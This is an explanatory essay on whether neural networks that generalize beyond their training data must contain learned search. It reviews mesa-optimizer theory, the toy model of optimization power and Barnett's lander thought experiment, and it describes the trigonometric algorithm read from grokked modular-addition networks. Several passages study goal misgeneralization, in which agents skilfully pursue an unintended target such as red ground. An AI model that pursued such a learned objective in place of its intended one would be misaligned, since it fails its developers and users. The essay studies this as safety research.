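# Out-of-distribution generalization without goal-directed search in trained networks

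## What it means for a trained network to generalize, search or have an objective

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers choose a training objective, which is a formula that scores the network's outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores are good. A network generalizes when it also gives correct answers on inputs that were not used in this process.

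Good generalization alone does not show that a network has acquired a goal and works out ways of reaching it. The network may instead have learned a general algorithm, a procedure that works for a whole class of inputs. For example, a network that has learned column-by-column addition can correctly add numbers it never saw in training without having a goal. AI safety researchers care whether a network has a goal because a learned goal could differ from the intended one.

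### What training selects

In the simplest case training starts from $n$ examples, inputs $x_i$ with their right answers $y_i$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the quantity that training lowers as an average:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the network's output, and $\ell$ for the loss, a penalty that grows as the output departs from the right answer. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the average loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Reinforcement learning replaces the right answers with a reward that scores the results of the actions the network chooses. The algorithm then shifts the weights so that well-rewarded actions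 become more likely.

Neither procedure copies the formula into the network. The loss and the answers $y_i$ belong to the training program. After training, the network computes $f_\theta(x)$ from the input and the weights, so deleting the loss function would not change any output. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make the same observation in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and note that the training objective explains why training selected these weights over others.

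Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that selecting a reinforcement learning agent for earning reward does not by itself establish that the agent pursues reward. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, but the humans it produced mostly do not pursue that end. Selection also cannot separate reward from whatever reliably comes with it. If an agent earns reward only at a goal square, and the goal is the only red thing around, training favours reaching red things as strongly as it favours earning reward. Turner grants that an agent can come to pursue reward, but holds that this needs a separate argument. Mallen and Shlegeris generalize the idea in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. On their account, training strengthens internal patterns according to the behaviour they cause, so it can produce a system that seeks reward,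 one that seeks some distant end for which reward is useful, or a patchwork of narrow habits, all with equally good scores.

These arguments are about advanced systems, where they are mostly untested. In small networks, one can observe directly that fitting the training examples perfectly does not determine how a network handles other inputs. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 and followed them over a stretch of training in which every training answer stayed correct. Over the same stretch, accuracy on the remaining sums rose from zero to above 90%.

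### Three tests that share one name

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers on language processing, found no real agreement on which kind of generalization matters. The papers used the word for very different experiments.

The mildest test holds out random cells of a finite table. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, used tables such as addition modulo 97, where a sum starts again from zero when it reaches 97. This table has 9,409 cells. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The network trained on a random share of the cells and was tested on the rest. The paper's title became the name for a sudden rise in accuracy on held-out cells long after the network has fitted its training cells. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) still uses this design,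 training on a random half of the same addition table.

A network that fills in the held-out cells has done more than memorize, because a store of the training cells has no entry for the others. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) gives the usual meaning of "out-of-distribution", which is that the test data follow a different distribution from the training data. Random cells of one table follow the same distribution, and Zhao describes the held-out cells as missing entries with no distribution shift. With half the table in training, every row and column is about half full. About half of the held-out cells also have their mirror image in the training set; for example, 12 + 40 may be missing while 40 + 12 is present. Power and colleagues noticed that symmetric operations tend to need less training data, and suggested that their kind of network can easily learn to ignore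 the order of the two inputs. Standard grokking experiments therefore show generalization beyond the training cells, but not out-of-distribution generalization in the strict sense.

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, shows that a random split can be a weak test of generalization. Adding two-digit numbers column by column takes only 200 distinct steps, each of which turns two digits and an incoming carry into a digit and an outgoing carry. When Shintani held out a random fifth of all two-digit sums, the other four fifths still contained all 200 steps, and a simple program that recombined the steps recorded from them scored 100% on the held-out sums. The same program scored zero when Shintani instead held out particular pairs of units digits.

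That second split is an example of a stricter test, in which a whole region of inputs stays out of training. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study it with logical functions, and their smallest example can be worked by hand. Three voters each vote $+1$ or $-1$, and the network must learn the majority:

$$\mathrm{Maj}(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$$

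In the training data voters 1 and 2 never both vote $-1$. The product $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$ is then always zero, and one can add any multiple of it to the formula without changing one training answer. One such alternative is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3)$$

This formula matches the majority on all six vote patterns that occur in training, but for the votes $-1, -1, +1$ it returns $+1$, the minority vote. Because the training data fit both this formula and the true majority, the bias of the network and its training algorithm decides between them. Abbe and colleagues found that the networks they studied tend to learn the incorrect formula, because its terms multiply at most two votes together, while the true formula has a term that multiplies three.

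The remaining test uses inputs longer than any in training. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024) calls this length generalization, where a model trained on sequences up to some length $T$ must predict well on longer ones. Formally, the longer inputs are one more region left out of training, and Abbe and colleagues treat them that way, but they also require the network to apply its procedure more times than it did in training. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, point out that long sequences do not lie between short ones, so smooth interpolation cannot explain success on them. They also note that training never penalizes a network for failing beyond the trained length.

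*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares two learners on evaluating symbolic expressions. Both were trained only on computations whose written-out trace stayed below 595 tokens (the units of text a language model processes). On the mild test, held-out examples under that limit, both were nearly perfect. On the severe test, examples above the limit, the learner that writes its whole computation as one continuous trace degraded sharply, while the learner that splits the work into separate subproblems stayed accurate over most of the range. The scores under the limit did not predict this difference. Even a small change in the input can cause failure. Shintani's small network got 92% of two-digit sums right in the format of its training data, but under 0.1% when the same sums had an extra leading zero, such as 049+007 in place of 49+07.

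### The 2019 definition of an optimizer

Generalization comes in several strengths, and "having a goal" is even vaguer. Most of the safety literature starts from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition, under which a system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that "score high according to some objective function that is explicitly represented" within it.

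A system fits the definition only if it has a search space, a search and a represented objective. The search space is a set of candidates, such as outputs, plans or strategies. In the search, the system generates or compares candidates while it runs and keeps those that score well. The represented objective is whatever inside the system does the scoring. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger explained that when a search selects outputs by some criterion, that criterion "has become an objective of sorts", since so much selection goes into satisfying it. A trained network that fits the definition is a learned optimizer, for which the paper coined the term "mesa-optimizer".

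These definitions concern a system's internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of ordinary image classifiers, which they also count as systems that run no search. They use a separate term, behavioural objective, for the goal an observer would infer from what a system does, and they note that even a brick has one on a loose enough reading.

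"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a maze to illustrate how the objective a network represents can differ from the one it was trained on. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. The internal criteria "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical reward in every training maze. If the doors are later painted blue and red objects are placed in the maze, the agent may still go to the doors, or it may go just as skilfully to the red objects, a failure that later work calls goal misgeneralization. It may also fail to generalize at all, as a footnote in the paper adds. Going skilfully to the red objects establishes a behavioural objective, but whether the agent compares routes by an internal measure of redness or has merely learned to steer towards red is a further fact about its weights.

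Abram Demski observes in *Selection vs Control* that the definition covers systems that select among candidates but not control systems such as thermostats, which steer towards a result without comparing alternatives. Matthew Barnett asks in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* whether even humans would qualify, since most human optimization is implicit, although humans are the leading example in Hubinger and colleagues' paper. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. They also leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent goals that worry them.

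Machine learning researchers use the word in yet another way. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) reports signs that networks trained to predict sequences gradually optimize an internal prediction model while they run. This optimization improves the model's fit to the current sequence. Such a network can count as a learned optimizer without having an objective about anything outside its input.

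### A lookup table, a rule and a search

Zhao illustrates the distinctions with a toy task, addition modulo 5. The training data are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table that stores these sums has no answer for 2 + 4, but a rule that adds the two numbers and takes the remainder on division by 5 gives 1.

Another program could add by searching. It subtracts the second number (modulo 5) from each of the candidates 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, scores a candidate 1 if the result equals the first number and 0 otherwise, and returns the candidate with the best score. For 2 + 4, the subtractions give 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0. Only candidate 1 produces the required 2, so the program returns 1. This program has all the parts of the 2019 definition: a search space of five candidates, a search through them, and a represented objective, "subtracting the second number gives back the first".

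Testing on held-out sums can identify the lookup table, but no test of outputs can distinguish the rule from the search, because they give the same answers on all 25 possible pairs. They differ in how they compute those answers. The search also scores candidates it rejects, and one component determines what counts as a good candidate. Replacing that component would make the same loop solve a different problem. The rule computes its answer without rejected candidates or a scorer. Finding out which of the two a network contains requires looking inside it, or disabling parts of it to see what depends on them.

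A network that classifies usually gives every possible answer a number and reports the largest. This resembles a search that scores candidates, but counting it as search would make the term useless for distinguishing one such classifier from another. The step is built into the design of all of them, including any that have only memorized their training data.

Wrong answers can also fail to show whether a program searches. Suppose the training data consists of sums modulo 5 in which the second number $b$ is always 0 or 1. Since $b^2 = b$ for both values, a rule that computes $a + b^2$ fits the data perfectly. So does a search that accepts a candidate when subtracting $b^2$ gives $a$. For 1 + 2, both return 0 instead of 3, and both make the same kind of error for every larger $b$. An observer could describe either program as aiming at $a + b^2$, but only the search contains that objective,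 and the objective concerns numbers rather than any state of the world.

Two questions remain about trained networks. The first is what we can infer about a network's internals when it answers correctly on inputs absent from its training, beyond the fact that it is not merely a lookup table. The second is which failures on new inputs are evidence that the network represents an objective different from the intended one, and which show only that it learned a procedure that is wrong outside the range where training could correct it.

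## Theoretical arguments that generalization needs search, and their limits

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) set out a well-known argument that networks trained on varied tasks will tend to learn to search, because search copes best with new situations. A system that performs well needs a good policy, meaning a way of choosing its outputs. Most possible policies are bad, so something has to select a good one. They call this selection "optimization power" and measure it in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining policies, so ten bits narrow 1,024 policies to one.

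Training can tune a network's weights until it has good habits for every situation, or it can leave part of the work to the trained network, which searches for a good action in each situation it faces. Hubinger and colleagues expected tuned habits to be the better choice for many networks of the time, because developers used far more computation to train them than to run them. Board games looked like an exception. The best programs for chess, Go and shogi combined learned judgement with a hand-written tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. Most games soon reach a position that never occurred in training. Training can only supply habits meant to suit all positions, so it helps to have a search that can work out a move for the current one.

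### Dividing a budget of bits

A toy model in the paper makes the trade-off explicit. An environment has $N$ different instances, and training has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend. Producing a network that can do $x$ bits of searching at run time costs $f(x)$ of those bits. Training spends the rest on tuning habits and has to spread it over all $N$ instances. The learned search works in full on whichever instance comes up. Each instance therefore receives

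$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this total largest, provided that $f(x)$ does not exceed $P$.

As an invented example, suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits and each bit of run-time search requires ten bits of training, so $f(x)=10x$. The table gives the bits each instance receives.

| Number of instances | No search ($x=0$) | Some search ($x=50$) | All search ($x=100$) |
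|---|---|---|---|
| $N=1$ | 1,000 | 550 | 100 |
| $N=10$ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $N=100$ | 10 | 55 | 100 |

Putting everything into habits works best when there is a single instance, but with a hundred instances habits get only ten bits per instance, and search works much better. The break-even point is $N=10$, because each additional bit of search adds one bit to every instance and removes $10/N$ bits of tuning from each.

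The number of bits needed to build in search matters as much as the number of instances. Suppose a fixed 50 bits is enough to specify a loop that can keep testing candidates for as long as the hardware allows. If that loop contributes 200 bits, it is worth including even when $N=1$, since $950+200$ is more than 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues do not specify $f$. They assume only that it hardly depends on $N$, reasoning that an optimization procedure looks much the same whatever it is applied to. They also concede that $N$ is vague, because the same environment can be divided into instances in several ways, and that the model rests on "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

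### When one rule serves every instance

The model applies only if each instance requires "a completely distinct policy", because only this assumption justifies dividing the tuning by $N$.

Addition modulo 97 violates this assumption because a single rule gives the right answer to every sum. Every bit of tuning that goes into the rule benefits all 9,409 sums at once, so the bits don't have to be divided among them. Each sum receives $P-f(x)+x$, which is the formula with $N=1$. A network can therefore handle thousands of unseen inputs in a task that counts as one instance in the model. If each sum counted as a separate instance, 1,000 bits of tuning would come to about a tenth of a bit per sum, and a network without search should do little better than chance.

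$N$ depends on how little the solutions have in common, and the number or variety of inputs is a poor guide to that. Tic-tac-toe, an example from the 2019 paper, has thousands of possible positions, yet simple rules are enough for perfect play, and Hubinger and colleagues conclude that training doesn't need to produce a learned optimizer for it. Most interesting tasks probably fall between addition and the model's extreme case. Chess positions, for example, vary enormously, but the same tactical patterns recur in many of them.

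Experiments support the part of the argument that says training on diverse tasks pushes networks away from memorization. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports on transformers, the kind of network behind language models, trained to predict sequences from a varying number of tasks. With few tasks, the networks predicted as though every new sequence came from a task seen in training. With more tasks, they shifted to predictions that also suit new tasks. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, varied the number of related tasks on integers and permutations, and their initial results suggest that more tasks give a network richer internal representations. But neither experiment compares solving tasks by a general rule with solving them by search.

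*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that, when tasks vary enough, a sufficiently flexible learned planner can beat every planner with one fixed search setting, because it can adjust how it improves a plan to suit the task. The theorem compares only planners that already search, so it gives no reason to expect search where a rule would be enough.

Even in board games, a good move in a new position does not prove that a network is searching. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes how networks can absorb the results of a computationally intensive next-move search into their weights, as in Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 and Google's AlphaGo Zero. The search looks many steps ahead during training, and the network later needs far fewer steps to choose a move. It might be running a condensed search across its layers or using a learned shortcut. Some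 trained networks do plan, including the one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), but researchers had to examine that network's internals to establish this.

### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues also argue from simplicity. Training tends to favour functions with short descriptions, and a search procedure can be a very short description of complicated behaviour. Their example is a long maze. A list of every turn on the way out is long, while a general program for finding a path through any maze is fairly short, and its length stays the same however many mazes it has to solve. Training that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve all mazes, even if it was trained on only one ($N=1$).

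The same reasoning applies equally to rules. In the table of sums modulo 97, each entry is one of 97 numbers and takes about 6.6 bits to record, so the whole table takes about 62,000 bits. In an ordinary programming language, the rule is `(a+b)%97`, which is eight characters, or 64 bits. A program that tries all 97 candidates and keeps the one that passes a subtraction test takes about forty characters. Both programs are far shorter than the table, but the rule is the shorter of the two because the search needs arithmetic for its test and a loop around it. Program length is only a rough measure of simplicity in a network's weights, but the example shows that a preference for short descriptions is not a general preference for search.

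Search has the advantage when answers are easy to check but no short procedure produces them directly. Mazes may be an example, though not a clear-cut one, because keeping one hand on the wall leads out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary. This method can take detours, but it doesn't require comparing routes.

The 2019 paper presents a learned optimizer as "an example" of a compressed policy, one that exploits the general structure of a task, so such a policy could also be a set of rules. Later versions of the argument often mention only search and memorization, which leaves out a network that adds numbers by following a rule. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) write in *Institutional AI* that compression favours "optimization algorithms over lookup tables", and that encoding a policy directly for varied environments would take exponentially more parameters. *Deep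 Learning for Physicists* (2026) contrasts searching for a good answer by planning with memorizing a good output for each situation.

An online essay, *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, applies the two-option version to grokking, the late jump in accuracy on held-out inputs. In its scenario, a reinforcement learning agent has memorized a complicated policy. A small optimizer inside the network could take over some situations whenever the memorized behaviour for them is more complex than the optimizer plus a description of when to use it. Continued pressure toward simplicity would then expand the optimizer's role. The story is coherent, but grokking lends it little support. The essay's own illustration is a network that predicts the night sky, first from memorized planetary paths, then with epicycles and finally with Kepler's laws, which are a general algorithm. The Fourier algorithm that researchers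 found in the grokked network that inspired the essay is also a general algorithm. A commenter, LawrenceC, replied that the grokking work supplies no mechanism for learned optimizers. LawrenceC thought it hinted more broadly that simple solutions which generalize often exist but need many parts of a network to line up.

Other pressures in training work against search. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favour learned optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them. The candidate-testing program, for example, performs up to 97 subtractions to find a sum that the rule computes with one addition. A network with a fixed number of layers also has to finish within a fixed number of steps, which makes long searches difficult, though less so for networks that can store intermediate results from one step to the next. Gradient descent may also fail to find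 a search procedure, because it proceeds by small improvements and half a search procedure may improve nothing. Hubinger and colleagues leave open how strongly these pressures favour learned optimizers overall under realistic training methods.

### What correct answers can distinguish

One can put the inference from good generalization to search as a comparison of likelihoods. Suppose a network gives the right answer to ten sums modulo 97 that were absent from its training. A lookup table could only guess, and it would get all ten right with probability $(1/97)^{10}$, less than one in $10^{19}$. A correct rule gets them right with certainty, and so does a correct search. Writing $E$ for the ten correct answers, Bayes' theorem gives

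$$\frac{\Pr(\text{rule}\mid E)}{\Pr(\text{search}\mid E)}=\frac{\Pr(E\mid\text{rule})}{\Pr(E\mid\text{search})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{rule})}{\Pr(\text{search})}$$

The middle fraction is 1, so the odds between rule and search are the same after the test as before it.

The test can still make search more likely. Suppose an observer initially assigns a probability of 60% to memorization, 30% to a rule and 10% to search. Correct answers nearly eliminate memorization, which raises the rule to about 75% and search to about 25%. Search gains only because memorization has become so unlikely, and the rule is still three times as likely as search. An observer who had considered only memorization and search would end up almost certain of search from the same evidence. That error comes from leaving rules off the list, and more correct sums would not fix it.

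Correct answers can be evidence of search when no workable rule would produce them. A commenter on the 2019 paper proposed a game of this kind, whose one-player form starts from a random string of characters. On each of ten turns, the player adds an A or a B, and the game replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to predict without computing it. The player wins if the final code begins with a 1. A player who chooses letters by a simple rule wins about half the time, while one who tries out sequences in advance until one gives a winning code wins practically always. Twenty wins in a row on fresh strings would therefore be about a million times more likely from a player who searches than from one who follows a simple rule.

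The hash game refutes the claim that heuristics can match search on every task. The reply in the discussion was that the claim concerned "realistic" tasks, a category its proponent could not yet define. How much good performance reveals about search therefore depends on the task, especially on whether a feasible rule could have done as well. One obviously could for addition, but nobody has shown whether such rules exist for running a company or doing research.

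### The red-seeking lander

Failures can also be interpreted in more than one way. In January 2020, Matthew Barnett described a type of program he called a switch-case agent. It observes the world, identifies which of several known situations it is in, carries out the sequence of actions assigned to that situation, and then starts again, without ever comparing possible actions.

Barnett's example is a thought experiment based on Lunar Lander, a simulated game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. Two flags mark the pad, but the pad is also red throughout training, and the agent learns to respond to the colour. If red ground lies to the left, it fires its left thruster at 45% and its right thruster at 50%. If red ground lies to the right, it swaps the settings, and if red ground is directly below, it fires both at 35%. If the pad is instead blue and there is a red crater, the agent will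 steer smoothly into the crater.

Judged by behavior alone, this is goal misgeneralization, like that later seen in agents in the video game CoinRun, which ran to the end of a level and ignored the coin they were supposed to collect. But the lander contains no search and nothing that scores possible landings.

Barnett argued that even such a simple program could be a threat, because a switch-case agent might call very powerful subroutines, such as one for proving theorems or one for finding the fastest route to Paris. Someone pointed out that finding a route is itself a search. Barnett agreed but said that the fault would still lie in the outer program, which had misclassified the situation, while the route-finder worked correctly.

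Evan Hubinger was not persuaded by the example, which looked to him like ordinary optimization with an objective determined by a switch statement. He thought that an objective can be made up of separate pieces, and that researchers should be able to identify a fixed list of cases in a network easily. He would worry more about a system whose own optimization keeps changing its objective. He also thought that capabilities robust enough to be seriously dangerous would probably require optimization, though he was "pretty uncertain" about this.

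Barnett replied that one can invent an objective for anything. For example, one could say that a calculator maximizes the probability of producing whatever outputs its source code leads to. This description is true but gives no information beyond the source code. Barnett thought this mattered in practice because a tool designed to find a network's objective would fail on a network that has none.

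Barnett is right about the lander. Its three thruster settings do not amount to a represented objective, and "reach red ground" is at most a behavioural objective. Treating the two kinds of objective as the same would ignore a distinction that Hubinger's own 2019 paper set out to draw. The route-finder, however, compares routes and keeps the fastest, so an agent that uses it contains a search with an objective, even if the error arose elsewhere.

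The lander example does not refute Hubinger's point about dangerous capabilities, because a lander with three rules is little evidence of what a far more capable system would need. Barnett's appeal to powerful subroutines does not settle the question either, since the most impressive of them are searches. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who reviewed the exchange for a newsletter, agreed with Barnett that powerful agents could follow heuristics without searching, but noted that people with other intuitions had found the argument unconvincing. The disagreement remains unresolved. The lander proves that a system can skilfully pursue a wrong target without search, but whether this is possible in a system able to cause great harm is an empirical question that the example cannot answer.

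Placing a ridge between the spacecraft and the red ground could help tell the two kinds of system apart. The three-rule lander would fly into the ridge. A system that compared routes by how close they came to red would go around it, provided it could predict the collision. Detours around obstacles unlike any in training are better evidence of search than heading for the wrong destination, though a longer list of rules might imitate some of them. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* warns against expecting an "optimization module" separate from the rest of a network, so failing to find one inside a network would not prove that the network does no searching.

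### Narrow tasks as a safeguard

Narrow tasks should discourage learned search if varied tasks encourage it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest, drawing on Eric Drexler's work, that developers might build many separate AI services that together cover what a single general system could do. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that strong optimization for a bounded task removes everything the task does not need. An efficient translation system will not plan a vehicle's path, because the machinery for doing so would use resources without improving its translations. This depends on developers penalizing resource use and limiting the scope of tasks.

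The 2019 paper addresses whether search arises at all, whereas Drexler accepts even extensive search in a path-planning service, so long as its planning stays within its task.

Both proposals are consistent with a narrow service generalizing well, and Drexler lists good generalization within a domain among the potential advantages of separate components. If a service for adding numbers correctly computes sums it never saw in training, it is doing what its developers wanted, and a learned rule is enough to explain its success. Showing that the safeguard had failed would require evidence that the service searches according to its own objective or, for Drexler, that it models and plans beyond its task. Such a failure is possible even with very narrow training. In the maze example, Hubinger and colleagues describe how training on a single maze might produce a network that searches for a way through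 any maze.

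## Modular addition: the algorithm read from the weights

In the most extreme case of grokking that Power and colleagues reported in 2022, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the cells in the operation table. It fitted the training cells within 1,000 steps, showed almost no sign of generalizing for the first 100,000, and needed close to a million to get the held-out cells right. For some operations, such as $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the networks only memorized, even with 95% of the cells in training.

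Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyzed one network's weights to find out what it had learned by the end of training, which accuracy curves do not reveal. The network adds two numbers modulo 113, so its addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 cells, and it was trained on a random 30% of them. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its accuracy on the other cells rose to nearly 100%.

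The network is a one-layer transformer. It represents each of the two input numbers as a list of 128 values, combines the lists in an attention stage, and passes the result through 512 simple units called neurons. A final matrix of output weights gives each of the 113 possible answers a score.

### Addition as rotation

The network adds numbers by adding angles, much as people do on a clock when they work out that three hours after 10 is 1. It places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ is at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. At frequency 1, the numbers go round in order, in 113 equally spaced places. At frequency 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before it. The network relies on five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

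The input weights supply the sines and cosines of the two input angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The attention stage and the neurons combine them into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, following two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

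The output weights then compare the summed angle with the angle $\gamma = w_k c$ of every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

The left-hand side equals $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, and the score of $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at angle zero, so all five terms peak together when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because cosine repeats every full turn.

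Take 2 + 4 modulo 5 as an example. At frequency 1, each step of 1 is a turn of 72 degrees. The number 2 is at 144 degrees, with cosine −0.809 and sine 0.588, and 4 is at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The first identity gives $(-0.809)(0.309)-(0.588)(-0.951)=0.309$, and the second gives 0.951. These are the cosine and sine of 72 degrees, the position of the correct answer, 1. At frequency 2, each step is a turn of 144 degrees, and the same calculation again gives the position of 1. The candidate answers score as follows.

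| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

One frequency would be enough to pick out the right answer, but the second widens its lead. Extra frequencies matter much more with 113 numbers, because neighbours on a circle are only about three degrees apart. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 lands right next to the correct one and scores 0.998 out of 1, but at frequency 35 it lands almost opposite and scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, this wrong answer totals about 1.4, against 5 for the correct answer.

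### What removing frequencies establishes

Several measurements fit this description closely. The formula for the scores accounts for 95% of their variation across all inputs and candidates. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single frequency. The output weights depend almost exclusively on ten directions in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. But a regular pattern inside a network can be a by-product that doesn't affect its answers, so Nanda and colleagues also removed pieces and measured the effect on its performance.

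Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been a slight hindrance. Blocking the ten directions themselves raised the loss from less than a millionth to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network gets by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

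The answers therefore depend almost entirely on the five frequencies. If a leftover lookup table or a hidden search contributed to the answers, its result would have to pass through the same ten directions. Removing frequencies from the output does not alone show how the neurons compute the summed angle. To test that step, the researchers replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the fitted trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change.

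The same operations, applied to earlier stages of training, show when the circuit formed. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training sums without using the key frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, removing those frequencies did more and more damage to its training answers, so the circuit was forming alongside the memorized answers, although accuracy on held-out sums stayed low. The held-out loss dropped suddenly only during a cleanup phase between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, which removed the memorized part.

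Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, a standard setting that steadily shrinks all weights, because the finished circuit needs smaller weights than the memorized answers. The jump in accuracy is thus the late, visible result of a rule for adding angles gradually replacing the memorized answers.

The rule covers the whole addition table, but the network could not add a 114th symbol to anything because it would have no learned angle for it.

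### Does scoring every answer amount to search?

The last step of the algorithm looks a lot like the 2019 definition of an optimizer. The network scores each of 113 candidates and outputs the one with the highest score. The resemblance is closer than in an ordinary classifier, because this score has an exact formula that peaks at the candidate satisfying $a+b=c$. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes the output stage of such networks as a test of each candidate. For addition, the test amounts to subtracting $c$ from $a+b$ and checking whether the result is zero.

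The network finds the answer before it scores any candidates. In the example of 2 + 4, the two identities produce the point at 72 degrees without using any candidate. The scoring step then turns that angle back into a number by comparing the point with five fixed points and giving the highest score to the one that coincides with it. By contrast, the searching program for sums modulo 5 described earlier has no answer until it tries candidate 1 and finds that subtracting 4 leaves 2.

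Changing the scorer can make the search program subtract, but not the network. If the program accepts a candidate when adding the second number to it gives the first, the same loop subtracts instead of adding. In the network's algorithm, as Nanda and colleagues describe it, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 reach the output stage as the same point, because both sums equal 1 modulo 5. The differences 2 − 4 and 3 − 3 are 3 and 0 modulo 5, and no scorer can recover two different answers from one point. New output weights can only attach different labels to the sums, so the "objective" in those weights is a list of labels for results that other parts of the network have computed.

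Counting this step as search would also make every ordinary classifier an optimizer. That would include the network of Nanda and colleagues at epoch 1,400, which had only memorized its training data but already scored all 113 candidates.

For comparison, Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent whose designers built a tree search into it. TreeQN values actions by predicting the situations that different sequences of actions would lead to, so it has to work through the alternatives to find the best one.

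The addition algorithm does not require a network to score a list of possible answers. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to add modulo 23, with the letters A to W standing for the numbers. Given pictures of two letters, the model draws the letter for their sum directly, with no output stage that scores the 23 possible answers. The researchers held out each test pair in both orders, so the model could not get the answer by swapping the letters, and it still grokked. In the version with one fixed picture per letter, the model's internal activity contained the products of sines and cosines that the two identities require.

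### Clock, Pizza and a possible common form

Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method that uses the two identities the Clock algorithm. It requires multiplying values that depend on $a$ by values that depend on $b$, which an ordinary attention stage can do. When they fixed the attention so that it could not vary with the input, the network learned a different way to form the summed angle, which they call the Pizza algorithm.

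Pizza takes the midpoint between the two input numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both equal 4, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 2. The sum 7 + 9 also equals 4, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. All pairs that sum to 4 have their midpoints on the line through 2 and 8, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, and neurons can do that by computing absolute values, without multiplying the inputs.

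The method breaks down for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In general the Pizza score is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The first factor shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach opposite positions. The Clock formula has no such factor, so Zhong and colleagues could use this difference to tell the methods apart. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. The weakness near opposite positions also led to wrong answers. With only one circle left, this network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%, because inputs that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

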